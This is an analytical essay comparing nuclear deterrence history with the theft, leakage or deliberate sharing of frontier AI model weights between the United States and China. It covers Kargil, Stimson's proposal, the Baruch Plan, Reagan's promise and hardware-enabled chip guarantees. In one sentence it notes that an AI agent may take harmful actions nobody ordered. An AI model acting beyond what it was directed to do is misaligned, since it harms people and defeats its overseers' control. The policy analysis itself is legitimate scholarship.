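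*Nuclear Weapons Did Not Embolden Pakistan*, published in War on the Rocks, disputes the view of analysts Panda and Narang that nuclear weapons made Pakistan bolder for a time. Kargil also fits part of Waltz's argument. He wrote in 1981 that nuclear threats do not protect territory whose ownership is in dispute, and both governments limited the fighting, with Indian forces staying on their own side of the Line of Control.

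*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) explains the paradox with a formal model. In an unstable nuclear balance, at least one side has a reason to launch a nuclear first strike, so even a small war is frightening. In the model, this instability greatly reduces the chance of conventional war, so a more stable balance makes such a war more likely.

*Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* presents a model in which the strength of conventional forces affects how long a war lasts, and therefore how likely it is to escalate by accident. In this model, the nuclear era is more peaceful, but the small wars that still occur between nuclear states may be more aggressive and decisive.

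A stable nuclear balance allows hostile acts such as weight theft, since China can steal an American model without much fear of starting a nuclear war. A stolen model might convince Chinese leaders that American AI could not disarm them. That would give them less reason to attack American data centres, but it might make them bolder over Taiwan, as nuclear weapons made some Pakistani officers bolder over Kashmir. The argument that theft makes war less likely needs to account for these smaller conflicts too.

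### The years before an arsenal can survive

A country building its first nuclear weapons may alarm its rivals long before it can deter them. The Rising Powers Initiative reports a comparison across countries in which a state's risk of being attacked rose as it got closer to the bomb. The risk dropped sharply once the state had the bomb, though not below the risk for states that had never tried to build one.

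Waltz thought a preventive strike was most promising before the target had any nuclear weapons, because the target could not retaliate with them. Even then, the attacker would have to destroy the whole programme or be ready to strike again. Once the target might have a few warheads, he found such a strike hard to imagine.

China came close to being attacked both before and after its first nuclear test, in October 1964. In 1963–64, American officials considered destroying its nuclear facilities. According to *More Will Be Worse*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought a conventional attack would work but recommended considering nuclear weapons as well. State Department officials expected China to remain weak and cautious even with a bomb. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations approached Moscow, hoping it would join an attack or at least stand aside. When Moscow refused, fear of Soviet retaliation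 became a key reason not to attack.

In 1969, after clashes on the Soviet-Chinese border, Soviet aircraft practised bombing targets built to look like Chinese nuclear sites. The Soviet leadership did not approve an attack, at least in part because the United States had put its nuclear forces on alert.

China had no nuclear force that it could count on to survive a first strike until the early 1980s, more than 15 years after its first test. Sagan blames this partly on officers who wanted more missiles but did little to hide the ones they had. Waltz argued that even this weak force could deter the Soviets, because if they had found almost every Chinese missile, they still could not have been sure that none would reach a Soviet city.

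In both crises, however, a third power also helped prevent an attack. It is less clear which country would do so if the United States considered striking Chinese data centres running stolen weights. China would have to rely mainly on its own nuclear weapons, which it did not have in 1963. Those weapons would deter a large attack more than they would deter covert sabotage.

### What a stolen model shares with a bomb

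A new nuclear state becomes safer once it can punish an attacker. A stolen model does not by itself provide this protection, because its new owner would still have to use it to break into enemy networks, direct drones or design other weapons, and the damage these could do is uncertain. In the earlier example, a 0.5% chance of retaliation was enough to deter because the harm from retaliation would be 200 times what the attacker stood to gain. If an AI-assisted counter-attack would do only twice as much harm as the attacker stood to gain, the chance would have to exceed 50%. The United States and China can already punish each other with nuclear weapons, so Fearon thinks AI will change less between them than many people expect.

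The harm an AI conflict would do is also much less clear than that of a nuclear war. Hatz's review finds that scholars often contrast the lack of agreement about AI's dangers with the shared reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima. One government may consider a lead in AI decisive while another considers it only a commercial advantage. Governments therefore cannot make the simple calculation that Waltz relied on.

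AI also lacks a clear point at which a country has enough. Waltz observed that the British battleship Dreadnought made its predecessors obsolete in 1906, whereas a new missile does not make older ones obsolete, because missiles do not fight each other. AI models will often be more like battleships. An outdated model used to attack computer networks may face a newer model defending them, and could lose. A country with last year's stolen model would therefore still have a reason to race or steal again.

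Many scholars accept nuclear history as a source of ideas about deterrence but reject a closer comparison. According to Hatz, they tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has so many civilian uses. Yet Baum and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each credibly threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Such a threat could rest on missiles or cyberattacks, so the two sides would not need equally good models.

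Hidden copies of stolen weights would survive a first strike more easily than missiles would, but the data centres that run them might not survive. If AI agencies behave like the armed forces Sagan studied, they will buy more chips before they pay to disperse or bury the ones they have.

Few states have built nuclear weapons, partly because it takes a large technical staff years of work. Waltz thought unstable governments would seldom start such a project. Someone who steals an AI model's weights can skip the equivalent work, and anyone who gets the weights can copy them. A shortage of chips would still keep most countries from becoming serious rivals. A leak to terrorists would be a further danger, separate from the balance between the great powers.

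This difference limits how far nuclear controls are a model for AI. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues find the comparison between chips and uranium useful, but think that releasing trained weights, which could undermine controls on chips, has no direct nuclear parallel. Many scholars also doubt that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would work, because software spreads and changes in ways that nuclear material does not. Baker is more hopeful about inspections that focus on chips.

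Stolen AI is least likely to meet the condition that change be slow. Waltz described a pace of one new nuclear state every five years. A spy service might steal several generations of AI in that time. Even if each theft changed the balance only slightly, governments would have to learn each model's limits while the next model was already on its way.

A thief might control a stolen AI model less well than its developer would. Sagan expects poorer nuclear states to have cruder safety devices, and cites an Iraqi bomb design so unstable that UN inspectors thought it might go off on the workbench. The thief of an AI model would similarly lack the people who knew its faults. An AI agent may also take harmful actions that nobody ordered, a danger that nuclear weapons do not pose because a warhead cannot choose a target.

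The nuclear powers eventually cooperated to slow the spread of the bomb, through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that this became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw restraint as in their interest. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

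## Tolerating leaks compared with sharing capability on purpose

The United States could keep China roughly level with it in AI by tolerating leakage, which means deliberately leaving its models within reach of Chinese spies. It could also give China a model, or keep its lead and offer assurances about how it would use that lead. Hardly anyone recommends leakage as a way to balance power, but some writers oppose the security measures that would end it.

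### The case against locking China out

Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to protect weights from well-funded terrorist groups and from employees who might publish them on principle, but they think it is implausible that security could keep out a superpower. Closing every route for spies could take years of extreme focus. At most American AI companies, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals, and removing them would send their talent abroad. The remaining staff would have to move to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to fail anyway and to make a rival more likely to sabotage the project.

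They also think that publicly releasing a model that could help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than a superpower stealing it. Nobody can recall published weights, and terrorists are much more likely than a government to use them to make a bioweapon.

The argument about staff applies more to know-how than to weights, because a developer can keep the weights on isolated machines that few employees of any nationality can reach. It could then protect its models from China without expelling anyone, although its methods would still leak.

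Hendrycks and colleagues also take theft more seriously than their advice suggests. Their example of an escalation ladder puts stealing weights on the same rung as covertly damaging a training run, one step above ordinary spying. By that standard, tolerating theft means tolerating a form of sabotage.

Delaney's advice against security level 5 is only for people who prefer mutual sabotage to an American race. Weaker security would make cyberattacks easier and let rivals see into each other's projects. For people who prefer the race, he suggests hardening data centres. The dispute over level 5 is therefore largely about aims. Aschenbrenner and the Harrises want to keep China out to allow time for safety work. Someone who thinks capping the American lead prevents war has a reason to leave China a way in, even if they don't support mutual sabotage.

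The practical advantage of tolerating leaks is that it needs no treaty, trust or vote in Congress. But a president could hardly announce the policy, because the public would object and Chinese leaders might suspect that the weights were doctored, much as Beria suspected that the first atomic secrets Soviet spies obtained were a trap.

The policy would also have to last. If Washington cracked down once superintelligence was close, as Aschenbrenner predicts, America would already have lost its safety margin in the early years, and China would lose access just when it most feared falling behind.

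### Stopping terrorists but not China

RAND's scale suggests that a developer with level 4 security could keep its weights from all but a few terrorist groups, though China's top-priority operations might still steal them.

Security of this kind would make Chinese access unreliable. If China can mount four such operations a year, each with a 25% chance of success, it has a 32% chance of going a whole year without a new model. That is long enough for a large gap to open if AI is speeding up research. Russia could also exploit the same weaknesses, since a developer cannot weaken its defences against only one country.

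A developer can to some extent block criminal hackers without blocking states, because states have more skill and money, but it can hardly be this selective about its own staff. An employee who copies the weights to publish them looks just like one who copies them for Beijing. Background checks and tight limits on access, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend against ideological leakers, would also stop many Chinese recruits.

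If AI keeps narrowing the gap in skill between states and everyone else, developers will need level 4 or 5 security just to stop terrorists, which will also make it harder for China to steal model weights.

Even perfect selection would leave a second copy of the model in China, and others could steal that copy. Suppose each government that holds a model has a 2% chance each year of letting it reach terrorists. Over five years, the risk is about 10% with one holder and 18% with two. If China guards its copy less well and its yearly risk is 5%, the five-year risk with two holders rises to 30%.

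Open cooperation could reduce this danger in a way that theft cannot. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons through the Nunn–Lugar programme. The United States could similarly help China guard a model it had shared, but it could hardly offer to help guard a stolen one that China denied having.

### Stimson's proposal

Governments have considered open bargains of this kind before. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Henry Stimson, 11 September 1945) proposed approaching Moscow directly about the atomic bomb. The United States would offer to stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three governments agreed never to use one without the others' consent. The three might also share the civilian benefits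 of atomic energy.

In July, Stimson had doubted that America could safely share its discovery until the Soviet Union put its proposed constitution into effect. By September he thought that demanding political reform would only cause resentment. He admitted that his approach might let the Soviets produce bombs a little sooner, but he cared less about whether they needed four years or 20 than about whether they would be cooperative partners by then. He expected Soviet distrust to grow if America negotiated with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

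Stimson was offering restraint more than technology. In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Patterson supported Stimson's plan and pointed out that it did not include revealing how to make the weapon.

Truman never made the direct American proposal that Stimson had insisted on because he thought the Soviets would not take a large international debate seriously. In November, American, British and Canadian officials agreed on a common approach and then pursued it through the United Nations, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

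Soviet spies had already taken the design that Stimson would have withheld. The United States got nothing in exchange, neither a halt to Soviet work nor a promise about using the bomb. A policy of tolerating leaks has the same defect, because the government gives its rival a concession without asking for anything in return.

### The Baruch Plan

The American plan for atomic energy at the United Nations began with the Department of State's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The report proposed an international authority that would control the materials, plants and processes needed for atomic weapons. The authority would also do advanced research because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, a body that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognize new threats.

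The report left out penalties to avoid suggesting that America mistrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan in June 1946, added "immediate and certain" punishment that no country could veto.

The two sides disagreed about who should give up the bomb first. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the authority could ensure that no other state could build one. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted to ban the weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. Neither side changed its position over the next six months. On 31 December the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet Union was certain to veto it in the Security Council.

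Better drafting would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko, who concluded 40 years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. American officials refused to surrender theirs without adequate controls while their army was demobilizing and Soviet troops remained in Europe. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it.

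Espionage may have been a minor cause. The plan would have released information in stages as controls came into force, but the Soviets had already stolen the most useful part, so they had less reason to accept inspectors in return. They would surely have wanted their own bomb anyway.

A similar plan for AI would be easier in some ways. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers have less zero-sum relations than those of 1946 and know more about each other. But private development, the difficulty of verification and the lack of a clear point at which a country has enough AI would make agreement harder.

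### Reagan's promise

In the 1980s, President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative researched defences against nuclear missiles. A perfect shield would have let America attack without fear of retaliation, so Reagan promised to share the technology with the Soviet Union once it worked.

At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan that he could not take his offer to share the planned missile shield seriously, because the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment or dairy machinery. Gorbachev wanted research on the shield confined to the laboratory, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

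Reagan offered to share a missile defense system that did not exist, and a later president would have had to deliver it. An American promise to share superintelligence would have both weaknesses. Washington also restricts the chips China can buy, so Chinese leaders could reasonably doubt the promise, as Gorbachev doubted Reagan's. Sharing a modest model now would be better evidence of good faith than promising a much stronger one later.

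### Rewards and promises

Karl Mueller argues for positive incentives in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A government deciding whether to attack compares war with the peace it expects, so making that peace more attractive can prevent an attack, just as threats can. In 1941 Japan started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and he thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in AI might feel the same desperation.

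His options include joint development, technology exchange between American and Chinese companies, and openness about American intentions. The United States could even leave its AI infrastructure vulnerable on purpose, so that China could punish it for misbehaving. That would be hard because private companies own most of the infrastructure and much of it is redundant. Another option is an international project without China, which might still reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to restrain Washington.

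Mueller doesn't expect much of this to work between the United States and China soon, but thinks rewards may be more useful with other countries. He says rewards work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. This favours ongoing access to a model over a single gift of its weights. He also warns that shared technology makes a rival better at attacking. A model that helps Chinese engineers find flaws in their own software would also help them find flaws in American software.

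Assurances avoid this problem because the leader gives away no capability. A leader that can reassure its rival without closing the gap also keeps its safety margin. But Patell and Guest doubt that a rival would believe pledges alone. If an ambitious government would gain 100 from domination and lose 20 from a ruined reputation, it would make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and then break it.

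Spending money to show good intentions does not help either, because an America that planned to dominate China would spend the same amount. It would gain at least as much from avoiding an early attack as a peaceful America would. Holding so much power might also change leaders who had meant to keep their word.

One remedy is escrow, in which America would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it broke its word. For example, it could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if America attacked. But by then America might be strong enough to take them back, or so rich that it would not care about losing them. Patell and Guest present this idea as speculative and far outside current policy.

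American developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. To rely on this, China would have to verify that the models followed this rule, that their successors would too, and that America had no secret model without it. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise that would bind the United States once it could ignore international pressure. But he points out that domination might do America more harm than good, through lost trade or retaliation with a few surviving Chinese warheads.

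### Guarantees built into chips

Promises would matter less if the hardware enforced them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a security processor to each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove to other countries what the chip had been used for, or block computations that broke agreed rules.

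Several of Aarne and Petrie's ideas would preserve a balance of power. The chips could enforce limits on the size of models or the computing used to train them. These limits would slow a leader down, but it could still pull ahead by finding better algorithms, especially if AI helped. Rivals could also hold a mutual veto, where each could disable much of the other's computing. Aarne and Petrie compare this to a less explosive version of mutual sabotage. They expect countries to use the veto mainly as leverage to get a leader to slow down or share its technology.

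The proposal closest to theft is to share the leading models themselves. China could run an American model privately on its own protected chips without being able to extract the weights or remove the safeguards. The system could also prevent America from withdrawing the model later. China might pay a market price for access, and America would keep some control over where the model spread. The country with more chips could still run more copies.

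Everything would depend on secure chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one in every thousand devices. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised chips into production, the tests would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. But they note that a thief may need to break only one device to extract a model, and the tests would catch a single bad chip only 0.1% of the time. They propose other protections, including assigning chips to customers at random. Still, the system looks better suited to preventing a large secret training run than to keeping one model file from leaking.

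The two governments would also want different guarantees. A leader would prefer to promise only to leave its rivals' sovereignty and nuclear deterrents intact, which would let it keep most of its advantage. A laggard would prefer an enforced balance, and would do better to demand it before it fell too far behind to bargain. Either kind of agreement would need international oversight of chip factories and a register of older chips that lack the new processor. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop.

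### How the routes compare

| | Tolerated leakage | Giving China the weights | Access through protected chips | Assurances alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the timing | Mostly the thief | America | Both, under agreed rules | America |
| What China learns | Whatever its spies can copy | The model, and any safety findings America adds | What the model can do | What America promises and can prove |
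| What China must trust | Its spies and the copy | That America has no better model in reserve | The chips, and that America has no better model in reserve | That America will keep its word when it is much stronger |
| Risk of further spread | High | High, but America can help to guard the copy | Lower, unless someone breaks a chip | None added |
| Whether America can reverse it | Only by stopping later thefts | Only by withholding later models | Depends on the design | Yes, by breaking its word |

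Deliberate sharing has a clear safety advantage, because a government that shared a model could include its test results and require precautions in return. Both governments would also know about the transfer, so neither would misjudge the lead because of it.

The risk of losing access matters as much as the access itself. In the earlier example of preventive war, an American breakthrough would reduce China's power by 15 points, or by only 5 if China quickly obtained the model. China would attack to avoid an expected loss of more than 7.8 points. If *r* is the chance that China loses its access, its expected loss is 5 + 10*r* points. China therefore refrains from attacking only if it thinks *r* is below 28%. The calculation is the same whether America breaks a promise to share the model or catches a spy who is leaking it.

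The best argument for tolerating leaks over sharing openly is that Chinese leaders might well trust their spies more than an American promise, because spying does not depend on American goodwill. But both kinds of access are likely to fail at about the same time, because America would have the strongest reason to stop sharing just when its AI became good enough to shut the spies out. Sharing through protected chips would avoid this problem because America could not withdraw the access. That is its main attraction, but also the reason American officials would find it the hardest option to accept.

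Tolerating leaks also makes a later bargain harder. China has little reason to accept inspections or limits in exchange for a model it can steal. The United States would therefore have to secure its weights before it could trade access to them, and China might see the added security as preparation for a bid for dominance. The United States could announce its terms before securing the weights, but the two governments might then argue about who had to go first, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over the Baruch Plan.
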